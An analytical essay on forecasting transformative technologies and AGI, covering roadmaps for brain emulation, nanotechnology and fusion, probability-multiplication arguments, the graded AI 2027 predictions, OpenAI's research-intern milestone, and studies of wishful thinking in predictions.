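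The roadmap for brain emulation also lists what must be true for the plan to work. The most important assumption is "scale separation", meaning that below some level of detail, the small events in a brain don't need to be modelled one by one. Software that imitates an old computer, for example, copies its stored bits but can ignore the movements of its electrons because they don't affect the result. If brains have no such level, emulation would be severely limited or impossible. Researchers can test this cheaply by emulating a small system, such as a retina, at several levels of detail and comparing each version with the real one.

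Sandberg and Bostrom took this approach from the computer scientist Nick Szabo, who calls it "falsifiable design". He thinks nobody should rely on a proposal for an untried technology unless its designers list their untested assumptions and the experiments that would check them. That is a good standard for any roadmap, but Adams and colleagues had no equivalent.

Some steps are much easier to forecast than others. Computers improve because people buy them for other purposes, so their trend is fairly easy to extend. Few researchers work on scanning large amounts of brain tissue or on inferring from an image how a connection between neurons behaves, and Sandberg and Bostrom consider such specialised steps the hardest to predict. Their method gives the earliest date by which computers and scanners could be good enough, provided someone knows how much detail an emulation needs. At their workshop,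 most experts chose levels 4 to 6 on an 11-level scale of detail. Those levels range from modelling when neurons fire to modelling the chemistry inside them.

The workshop also agreed on a scanning resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. A human brain has a volume of about 1.4 litres, so a full scan would contain roughly 10^21 blocks of that size. Anyone can measure progress on this step. In 2025 researchers published a detailed map of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain, less than a millionth of the volume of a human brain.

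Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) puts a simple worm before insects, mice, larger mammals and people. Researchers had mapped all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* by 1986, but in 2008 they still lacked detailed measurements of the neurons' electrical behaviour. In 2024 other researchers published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, about 139,000 neurons, and a simulation based on it correctly predicted some of the neurons involved in feeding. Specialists still did not generally accept any emulation of the worm, 38 years after it was mapped. The roadmap had allowed for a more complex animal to come first, but the long delay is more troubling for anyone who thinks mapping is most of the work. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, has a group working on a substantially revised roadmap.

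In 2007, the Foresight Nanotech Institute, which promotes molecular manufacturing, and the research organisation Battelle published the *Technology Roadmap for Productive Nanosystems*. A productive nanosystem is a molecular machine that builds other structures with atomic precision by following instructions. Cells already contain one kind, the ribosome, which builds proteins. The roadmap describes two ways to start, either using DNA and proteins that assemble themselves or positioning atoms with the tip of a very fine probe.

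Work on the early steps has gone well. Chemists can now fold DNA into chosen shapes and design proteins that don't exist in nature. But these skills are useful in medicine and biology, so researchers would probably have developed them even if a general-purpose factory were impossible. Their success therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, which makes it little evidence that such a factory is possible.

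The later steps toward molecular manufacturing are the doubtful ones. In 2006, a committee of the American National Academies concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, efficient or error-free such manufacturing would eventually be. It recommended funding experiments that could be compared with the theory. Even the feasibility of the most important steps was therefore unproven.

### Fusion's good measurements and missed dates

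Fusion researchers have a clear goal and a measure of progress, both of which AGI researchers lack, and they have still missed most of their dates. To judge how close a fuel is to producing useful energy, they multiply its density, its temperature and the time it holds its heat. Between the late 1960s and the late 1990s, this "triple product" rose about 10,000-fold in the best tokamaks, doubling roughly every 27 months. A power plant needed about another factor of six, or 2.6 doublings. A forecaster who extended the trend in 1998 would have expected tokamaks to reach that level in 2004.

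When Wurzel and Hsu collected the records in 2021, the best tokamak results still dated from the 1990s, because the next gain needed a much bigger machine. That machine is ITER, which a group of governments is building in France. In 2006 the governments expected to switch it on in 2016. Under the 2024 schedule, research starts in 2034, and the fuel mixture for full fusion power follows in 2039.

Underfunding explains some of the missed dates. In 1976 American officials drew up a fusion plan with five possible budgets. The largest would have produced a demonstration plant by 1990, the next three by 1993, 1998 and 2005, and the smallest would never have produced one. Congress ended up spending less than even the smallest budget, so the plan's dates were never tested under the funding they assumed. But anyone forecasting when fusion power will arrive has to predict the budget as well as the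 physics, and physicists have no special knowledge of how much Congress will spend.

A lack of money doesn't fully explain why fusion forecasts have been missed. Researchers at the National Ignition Facility had a finished laser and a campaign to achieve ignition by 2012. They didn't achieve it until December 2022, because their computer models had overestimated how well the fuel would compress. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which has had plenty of private money, once expected net energy from SPARC in 2025 and now expects it in 2027.

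Good measurements made these delays easy to see but couldn't prevent them, because the triple product doesn't measure how quickly people can build a large machine. It also doesn't measure whether the walls of a power plant will survive years of neutron bombardment, or whether anyone will want to buy the plant's electricity. A forecaster with a good AI benchmark should expect the same problem with whatever the benchmark leaves out.

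### Multiplying the steps

If every step on a roadmap is necessary, the chance of reaching the goal can't be higher than the chance of completing them all:

P(all steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

If a plan has ten independent steps that must all succeed, and each has a 90 percent chance, the plan has about a 35 percent chance of success. At 60 percent per step, that falls to about 0.6 percent. A plan can therefore be unlikely to succeed even though no single step looks like a serious obstacle.

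Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) applied this reasoning in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, their entry in an Open Philanthropy contest. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. The judges' own estimates of the probability of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10 to 45 percent. Sanders worked at OpenAI and had done well in several forecasting contests, so the entry was informed by knowledge of the field. Each percentage in the table assumes that the steps above it have succeeded.

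| Step, by 2043 | Chance | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
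| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by advising caution | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| A pandemic doesn't derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

The five technical steps alone bring the chance down to 1.1 percent, so the estimate stays low even for a reader who thinks the worries about war and regulation are exaggerated. The cost step lowers the result most, and it depends on a disputed estimate of how many operations a brain does per second. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put this at 10^20 to 10^21, and estimate that computers are about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains. Cotra's estimate for the brain was 10^15. If she was right, that gap largely disappears. Raising the cost step from 16 to 80 percent would raise the final estimate from 0.4 to 2 percent.

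The forecast also depends on how the goal is defined. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders interpreted the contest as requiring large-scale use by 2043. A forecaster who cares only about whether AI could do cognitive work as cheaply as a human can drop the steps for robots and for the enormous growth in production. Her answer would then be 1.4 percent. It would be 7 percent, 18 times the original figure, if she also put the cost step at 80 percent and changed nothing else.

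### Problems with multiplying

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They discuss two ways such a method could be unfair, and critics of such arguments add a third.

The steps may share a cause, in which case multiplying their separate probabilities can understate the chance that all of them succeed. Suppose AI progress over the next twenty years is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each of ten steps has a 90 percent chance of success if it is fast and 30 percent if it is slow. Each step then has a 60 percent chance overall, and multiplying gives 0.6 percent for all ten. But the chance that all ten succeed is 35 percent if progress is fast and almost zero if it is slow, so the true chance is about 17 percent, nearly 30 times higher.

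The formula gives the right answer if the forecaster updates her estimates as she goes. When the first step succeeds, fast progress becomes more likely, so the second step should get 75 percent, the third 84, the fourth 88 and the rest about 90. People who fill in a list often forget to do this. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they did update. For example, in a world on its way to AGI, they expect much faster construction of chip factories than they otherwise would, but also more risk of war and regulation. This procedure is right, but it is very hard to follow by the ninth step, where they have to imagine a world that already has cheap AGI, good robots and huge chip factories.

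There may also be other routes. If each of ten steps could succeed in two independent ways, each with a 60 percent chance, every step would have an 84 percent chance and all ten together 17 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they chose steps general enough to cover almost any route, and that their only strong technical assumption is that AGI will run on ordinary transistors. Their second step, which requires AI to learn faster than humans, seems less general than that. If an AI system took ten years to learn surgery, as long as a person does, a company could still copy it into every hospital.

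The answer can also depend on how finely someone divides the goal, though in principle it shouldn't. A step with a 60 percent chance can be split into two steps with about 77 percent each, and the product stays the same. But a person who is unsure tends to give each step a middling number, and two steps at 60 percent give a product of only 36 percent. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". In one of his examples, the American election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages in August 2015 that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50 percent chance at each and arrived at about 2 percent. Trump won the nomination. This doesn't prove Silver wrong, since things with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen, but few people would have given Trump 2 percent a few months later, when he was leading in the polls and had survived several of the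 stages.

A forecaster who has listed the steps needed for AGI can check her estimate by also listing what would have to happen for AGI not to arrive. For it not to arrive by 2043, every company working on it must fail, every promising method must fall short, and nobody may find a new one for seventeen years. If her first list gave AGI a 0.4 percent chance of arriving, and multiplying the chances on the second gives a 5 percent chance that it won't, at least one list is badly wrong, because the two results should add up to 100 percent. Multiplying chances in this way is good for finding steps that a confident forecaster has skipped, such as building the power stations, but much less reliable for estimating the final probability.

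### How AI 2027 has fared

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a detailed story in which AI takes over coding, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the group wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be with that much detail. He accepts that adding detail makes a story less likely to be true, since every part has to be right, but detail also gives other people something to check.

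The AI Futures Project has done much of the checking of its AI 2027 predictions itself. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the actual pace of change with the pace the scenario predicted, so a pace of 0.5 means things changed half as fast as predicted.

| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified reaches 85% by the middle of the year, from 72% | 74.5% |
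| Leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion in June | October |
| METR's 80% time horizon rises along a set curve | 1.04 or 0.66 of the predicted pace, depending on the curve |

The last row has two answers because the curve in the original publication contained an error. Progress was slow compared with that curve but on time compared with a central run of the model behind it. The faulty questions in SWE-bench Verified may also explain part of the miss in the first row.

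The group put progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace and judged most of the unmeasured predictions to be on schedule. It got the 65 percent figure by averaging across categories. Averaging the 15 predictions individually would have given 75 percent, and taking their median would have given 84 percent. The group averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. This is a fair reason, and the choice made the group's own forecast look worse.

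One of the lowest grades was for how much AI speeds up research on AI software, the most important measure because it drives everything later in the story. This grade compares one estimate with another. AI Futures Project explains that it had set its figure for early 2025 too high because METR had not yet published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original figure for the start of the year.

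In mid-2026 AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70 and 90 percent. Some of the rise may come from the group no longer grading the old predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. It also recorded a clear miss, because it saw no sign that China's government had brought the country's AI projects together in mid-2026, as happens in the story.

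The group uses the pace to adjust its dates. Its next big milestone is the "automated coder", which AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point where an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. If the story put this about 20 months after publication, a pace of 75 percent would move it to 27 months, or mid-2027, and a pace of 60 percent to 33 months, or early 2028. These match the group's dates. Kokotajlo's own median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of 2026, a larger shift than the six months between those two dates.

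This milestone is clearer than "AGI", but no company is likely to face that choice, so someone will have to guess what a company's managers would do. The grades also provide little evidence about the later steps. Critics of *AI 2027* mostly doubt that automated coding would lead to automated research, and then to superintelligence within a year. Revenue and coding scores could rise on schedule whether or not the critics are right.

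Even so, the group gave its critics far more to check than most forecasters do. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the author gives Anthropic some credit for predicting powerful AI by early 2027, but wishes it had defined the prediction more precisely and added predictions for the period before then. He had to write his own definition, under which he thought the prediction had about a 6 percent chance of coming true.

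### OpenAI's research intern and automated researcher

OpenAI's roadmap has only two steps, an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced them in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026).

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, "according to our measurements", it had reached the first goal, a research intern, on time. OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that works under people's direction and can do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI set the goal, held the data and judged that it had met its own definition.

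The evidence OpenAI published doesn't settle whether its system met the definition. The longest tasks it discusses in detail would take a person four to eight hours, well short of a few days. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful ones. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but OpenAI acknowledges that agents still need a lot of human steering, especially on complex tasks. The definition requires only that the system "can" do such tasks, without saying how often or with how much help.

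A defender could reply that human interns also fail and ask for help, and nobody has published their success rate on the same tasks. The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?* reports that Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, said he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. He is well placed to judge, but he works for the company that set the goal.

OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. As eWeek points out, the figure measures how much work staff hand over to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. It includes time agents spend on failed experiments.

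The second goal, an automated researcher, is vaguer. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI describes a system that works under human supervision to make progress in deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human intentions. Neither description sets a limit on how much supervision the system could need and still meet the goal.

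People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up only a tiny share of what the agents produce. A researcher differs from an intern mainly in doing that kind of work, so meeting the intern goal is only weak evidence that OpenAI will meet the 2028 researcher goal. Suppose OpenAI had a 90 percent chance of announcing its intern on time if it was going to meet the 2028 goal, and a 60 percent chance if it wasn't. The announcement would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and would raise a 30 percent chance of meeting the 2028 goal to 39 percent.

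OpenAI could make the second date much easier to check by choosing the tests now. It could name a set of open research questions, limit how often people may step in, and ask outside researchers to judge the results without knowing whether a person or a machine produced them. It should also record the reason for any delay. OpenAI has said it will slow or stop development if it can't make its systems safe, and this year it paused some training for that reason. Its date is therefore conditional, like the dates in the American fusion plan of 1976. If March 2028 passes without an automated researcher, outsiders will need to know whether the research was too hard or the company chose to wait.

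## Wishful forecasting and the record of past predictions

OpenAI judged its own success at building a research intern, and it gains if investors expect it to reach its 2028 goal on time. The 2028 date may still be right, but OpenAI's stake in it is a reason to ask how much of a forecast comes from evidence and how much from what the forecaster wants.

### How wishes get into forecasts

Wishes can distort forecasts in four ways, and an undefined goal makes each of them worse.

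Wanting an outcome can make a person think it more likely. Psychologists call this desirability bias or wishful thinking. Someone who hopes that AGI will cure her illness may expect AGI in ten years instead of twenty. Because AGI has no agreed definition, she can arrive at ten years by picturing a version that is easier to build, without noticing that she has changed what she is forecasting.

People who expect fast progress in a field are more likely to join it. Suppose 1,000 equally well-informed students guess how long AGI will take to arrive, and their guesses are spread evenly from 10 to 100 years, with a median of 55. If only those who guess 40 years or less become AI researchers, the median among researchers is 25. Even though every student guessed honestly, a survey of the researchers would give a median date 30 years earlier than a survey of all the students. Without a measure of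 partial progress, the researchers may never find out that they were too hopeful.

Publishers and funders tend to prefer bold predictions. If only the researchers who expect AGI within 20 years write books about it, the median date in those books could be 15 years away even if most researchers expect it later. A bold prediction is also less risky to make when the goal is undefined, because critics will struggle to show that it failed.

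A forecaster can gain from being believed, whether or not she believes the forecast. A company that says AGI is near may attract money and staff, and a professor who has always said it is far off has a reputation to protect. Without an agreed test for AGI, the company can declare success early and the professor can keep raising the standard. Readers can't simply infer what a forecaster wants from the forecast and correct for it. According to SPSP's *Our predictions about future events affect people's impressions*, people take a forecast as a sign of what the forecaster wants and are often right, but supporters of a political party sometimes predict its defeat.

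### Experiments on wanting an outcome

Before the American presidential election of 1932, 93 percent of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73 percent of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Wishful thinking is one possible explanation, but Krizan and Windschitl (2007) describe others in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*. A voter who hears mostly good things about a candidate may come to like him and also expect him to win, and some voters back a candidate because they expect him to win. To isolate the effect of desire on expectations, researchers have to control which outcome each person wants.

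In 1951 the psychologist Marks tested wishful prediction in children using packs of cards. In one pair of packs, one card in ten had a picture on it. Almost half the children expected to draw a picture card when it would win them a point, but none did when it would lose them one. Two years later Irwin repeated the experiment with students and found a much smaller difference. Across all the packs, 61 percent expected a marked card when it would win points and 48 percent when it would lose them.

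Krizan and Windschitl combined the experiments of this kind that they could find. The ranges in the table are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| What people judged | What they gave | Samples | Average effect of wanting the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games of chance | A prediction of what would happen | 12 | Odds ratio 2.26 (1.89 to 2.71) |
| Games of chance | A probability or a level of confidence | 9 | 0.01 standard deviations (−0.10 to 0.12) |
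| Contests and similar events | A probability | 5 | 0.20 standard deviations (0.08 to 0.31) |

An odds ratio of 2.26 is a moderate effect, roughly equivalent to 40 percent of people predicting a card when they don't want it and 60 percent predicting it when they do. An effect of 0.20 standard deviations is small, and 0.01 is practically nothing.

The middle row may be low because the players knew how many cards had marks and could repeat the proportion. The players in the bottom row had no such number, and their results varied widely. In two experiments with darts, people gave their own team a chance 3 to 10 percentage points higher than their opponents gave it, even though the researchers had formed the teams arbitrarily. In a trivia contest, people were too optimistic about a teammate on easy topics and too pessimistic on hard ones, which left no overall effect. Two experiments that found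 no significant effect are missing from the 0.20 average because too little of their data was published, so the true average may be lower.

Later work supports the distinction between predictions and probability judgments. In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues led people to prefer one team in a close basketball game, then showed them most of it. Some were asked which team would win, and others which team was more likely to win. The two questions are logically the same, but the people asked which team would win favoured their preferred team more strongly. Park and colleagues think people treat a prediction as an invitation to follow a hunch. They also cite a study of petroleum experts, many of whom predicted that a well would succeed after giving it less than a 30 percent chance.

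Wishes also affect predictions more when the evidence is unclear. Windschitl and colleagues (2010) paid people if a particular answer to a trivia question turned out to be correct. The payment had no significant effect on predictions overall, and changed them only on questions designed to be almost impossibly hard. In *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Windschitl, Miller and colleagues had people predict races between toy cars, and found that wishes biased predictions more when the two cars looked equally fast.

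Fear may cause more wishful thinking than hope does. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which 1,714 people identified patterns on a screen. Some of the patterns could bring a mild electric shock or a loss of money. People were worse at recognising the threatening patterns, especially when the patterns were hard to tell apart. When the same money was presented as a possible gain, the wishful thinking disappeared and people leaned slightly toward pessimism.

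A 2010 study reported that people judge an outcome more likely when they have a stake in it, whether they want it or dread it. FORRT's *How prevalent is wishful thinking?* records that de Molière and Harris could not reproduce this result in 2016, and that their combined analysis favoured no effect.

These experiments concern events minutes or days away, so applying them to AGI takes some guesswork. If the effect on stated probabilities is similar, wanting AGI would move a forecaster's probability by a few percentage points, but it could move a single predicted date much further. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 25 percent chance of arriving in the 2030s and a smaller chance in every other decade. Her best single answer is the 2030s, although it will probably be wrong. *Prediction that conflicts with judgment* reports that when even the most likely outcome is improbable, people often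 don't name it and instead follow a gut feeling or choose at random. A wish can easily influence that choice.

### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of AI predictions. It draws on 257 predictions that researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI, had collected from literature going back to 1950. Of these, 95 included a date for when AI would match human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. When a forecaster gave a year with a 50 percent chance, Armstrong used that year. He replaced a range with its midpoint and a group's answers with their median. When a forecaster gave only a date for AI slightly below or above human level, he used that date unadjusted.

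The predictions often differed by fifty years, but 34 of the 95 (36 percent) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. A cynical explanation is that an author who says "twenty years" gets credit for working on something important and will have moved on before anyone can check.

The pattern could also arise without wishful thinking. A forecaster who gives AGI a constant 5 percent chance each year will always say "twenty years", the average wait at those odds. Armstrong's midpoint rule may also add to the cluster, since he would record "in 10 to 30 years" as 20. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) finds only weak evidence that forecasters tend to say "about 20 years", and little sign that a bias causes it.

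Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes–Garreau law", the claim that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, a magazine editor, named it in 2007 after the researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's likely date of death for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates, or 22 percent, fell within five years of it. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after, about nine would have fallen within five years of it.

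This is good evidence against the law in its exact form, but weaker evidence against a looser version, that people favour dates they will live to see. A 30-year-old who predicts an intelligent machine in twenty years because she hopes to meet one fits the looser version, but she counts against the exact law because she expects to live much longer than that.

Armstrong and Sotala found a similar spread of waiting times among 15 predictions whose dates had already passed, and concluded that newer predictions might suffer from the same errors. That comparison is weak because only predictions with early enough dates could have failed by 2012. A 1970 prediction that AI would arrive in 2050, for example, couldn't yet be counted as a failure.

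### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts apparently rested on a misread spreadsheet column. The finding had seemed to show that expertise was useless for predicting when AI would arrive. Katja Grace noticed that their published spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert (*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, 2016). They had apparently used a column about how each person reached a date. One of its labels, "expert authority", applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, and these are exactly the numbers of "experts" and "non-experts" in their study.

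That label seems to cover both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts' statements. An AI researcher who supported her predicted date with a model would have been grouped with the non-experts. Five people were in both groups, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Both authors accepted that the finding was based on a mistake.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the kind of person who made them.

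| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

So the groups differ, although the data are thin. The percentages are consistent with groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, in which case the 13 percent in the "others" row would be a single prediction. The table also can't show which group is right.

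The rest of the study mostly holds up, because the wide disagreement, the cluster around 20 years and the Maes–Garreau test don't depend on the misread column. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated the faulty comparison two years before Grace found the mistake.

### How much selection could matter

In the same collection of predictions, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside that subfield. People outside AI expected it several decades after that. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats these gaps as rough upper limits on the bias caused by optimists choosing the field. The true bias could be much smaller, since AGI researchers may give earlier dates because they know more. Still, AGI researchers and other AI researchers made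 29 of the 41 statements since 2000, so their views dominate the public record.

Selective publication probably has a smaller effect. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* compares public statements with surveys, which people answer whether or not they have something exciting to say, and finds that the statements predict AI less than a decade earlier. In its example, ten people write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of this century. Only those who expect it before 2050 have a reason to mention it, so a reader who collects predictions from the books finds only early dates.

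Record-keeping can add to the problem. Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor have a bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. An early version of the data listed Kurzweil's side as a prediction and left out Kapor's.

These estimates are rough, but a bias of one or two decades would matter far more than a few percentage points of wishful thinking. Someone correcting a forecast for wishful thinking should therefore start with how its author entered the field and got published, which is also easier to find out than the author's private hopes.

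### McDermott's names and Dreyfus's first steps

In an early warning about wishful thinking in AI, the 1976 paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped the programs would have. A programmer who calls a routine "UNDERSTAND" may convince herself and her readers that it understands. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believed it understood. He also thought the General Problem Solver, a 1950s program that solved puzzles, would have caused less excitement if it had been called "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

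His test still works. If OpenAI had called its "research intern" G0034, it would have announced only that G0034 could do some research tasks, often with human help. The word "intern" may still be fair, but the company would have to justify it.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI for decades, used the term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that an early success begins a continuous path to the goal, so that any improvement counts as progress toward it. His brother Stuart compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. The monkey is higher up, but monkeys would climb trees whether or not anyone could ever reach the moon. The climb therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, which means it is almost no evidence that a moon landing is possible.

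Armstrong and colleagues compared Dreyfus's criticism with the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, in which scientists hoped for significant advances from one summer's work. They argue that, by any reasonable standard, people at the time should have trusted the Dartmouth scientists more, since they were experts in the subject and Dreyfus was an outsider. But the scientists turned out to be wildly wrong and Dreyfus very prescient. Armstrong and colleagues think Dreyfus's work could have helped the field if he had been less hostile to the people in it.

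Dreyfus was less reliable on particular abilities. In 1965 he mocked chess programs for playing worse than amateurs, and two years later a program beat him. In 1997 a computer beat the world champion, mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, which was not how Dreyfus thought people played. The Wright brothers' gliders were a first step that did lead to an aeroplane, so a forecaster who knows about the first-step fallacy still needs some other way to identify which first steps won't lead to the goal.

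### Forecasts that were too cautious

Several recent forecasts have instead underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. Across four questions about AI tests, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts 24.6 percent.

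Forecasters had made a similar mistake a year earlier. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict scores on four AI tests. They expected the best score on a set of competition mathematics problems to be about 13 percent in June 2022, but it was 50 percent. They overestimated the score on only one test, which measured how well image-recognition systems resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

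Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scores AI researchers' forecasts of particular milestones, such as AI playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker. The researchers expected six milestones too early and six too late, and most of the errors were small.

People who would prefer that nothing changed also have reasons for wishful thinking about AGI. A translator who expects AGI to make her skills worthless has a motive to think it far off, as does an official who would have to rewrite every plan in his department. The electric-shock experiments suggest that this kind of dread may distort judgement at least as much as hope. But nobody has shown that the cautious forecasters of 2021 and 2022 had such wishes. Superforecasters earned their records on questions where things usually change slowly, and expecting the same of AI would produce the same error without any wishful thinking.

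The misses also concern tests with clear scores, so a forecaster who was too cautious about mathematics problems may still be right about work that nobody can score. The original *AI 2027* forecast was far too optimistic about the work people do inside AI companies.

### How long-range technology forecasts have turned out

AI forecasts look less unusual when compared with forecasts of technology in general. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that fewer than half had arrived on time. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communications came true, a much higher share than in other fields.

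Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti found more encouraging results in 2018 when they checked 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020. They judged the forecasts quite accurate overall, but accuracy differed sharply between technologies that handle information and those that produce physical effects.

The measured accuracy of Kurzweil's predictions depended heavily on who judged them. In 1999 he described the world of 2009 in detail, and he later scored his own predictions as 86 percent correct. Volunteers recruited by Armstrong and colleagues judged fewer than half correct. The researchers still considered this surprisingly good for such specific predictions ten years ahead, but they thought his inflated self-assessment cast doubt on his later predictions.

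A hit rate is also a poor measure of skill unless we know how hard the predictions were. Someone who predicts that computers will get faster will usually be right, but has shown much less skill than a forecaster who is right 40 percent of the time about things that everyone else gave a 10 percent chance.

These records are also a poor guide to AGI because judges can score only predictions they can interpret. Luke Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, reviewed long-range forecasts in 2019 and found that most were too vague to judge or came without probabilities. The scored forecasts therefore underrepresent undefined goals such as AGI. If people are worse at forecasting such goals, as seems likely, the published hit rates overstate the likely accuracy of AGI forecasts.

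### Remedies and the evidence for them

The simplest remedy is to ask for probabilities. In the card games, wanting an outcome clearly affected what people predicted but had almost no effect on the probabilities they gave. Asking for more detail may not help. Earlier research suggested that people become less overconfident if they assign a probability to every possible outcome. Hu and Simmons (2023) tested this in ten studies of sports games and other people's preferences, and found that assigning probabilities this way usually made people more confident.

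Dated bets give people a reason to be accurate, but money does little to remove wishful thinking. In card games, Krizan and Windschitl found an odds ratio for wishful thinking of 2.09 with incentives or instructions to be accurate and 2.31 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Engelmann and colleagues raised the bonus for a right answer by a factor of up to 200 and saw less wishful thinking only in a task where extra effort could make the pattern clearer. They also cite a study in which football fans offered up to $50 for accuracy were still too optimistic about their own team. Extra effort can't settle what "AGI" means, so larger stakes may not help much in forecasting it.

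A bet is still useful because both sides have to agree in advance on what would settle it. Kurzweil and Kapor wrote detailed rules for their Turing test, and the list of ten tasks that Marcus applied to GPT-6 Astra also came from a bet. If either bettor later wants to change the criteria, the other can point to the written terms.

Recording forecasts in advance prevents people from misremembering what they expected. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a Forecasting Research Institute project, has also asked its panelists to explain their reasoning. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words. If a forecast fails, readers can then see whether the reasoning was bad or the forecaster was unlucky. Scoring forecasts can also identify good forecasters, since superforecasters have stayed accurate over several years, at least on short-range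 questions.

Feedback doesn't always correct wishful forecasting, however. Massey (2011) argues that experience can help people tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones without reducing their optimism, because it also gives them better reasons for the prediction they prefer. He and his colleagues followed American football fans through a season and found them as optimistic about their own teams after four months as after four weeks.

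Direct evidence supports using **independent evaluators**. Volunteers scored the same predictions that Kurzweil had scored himself and reached a very different total. Evaluators may have wishes of their own, so it helps to choose several who disagree about AI and to hide the forecaster's name from them. When the name cannot be hidden, Armstrong and Sotala suggest asking whether the prediction would be more or less convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber.

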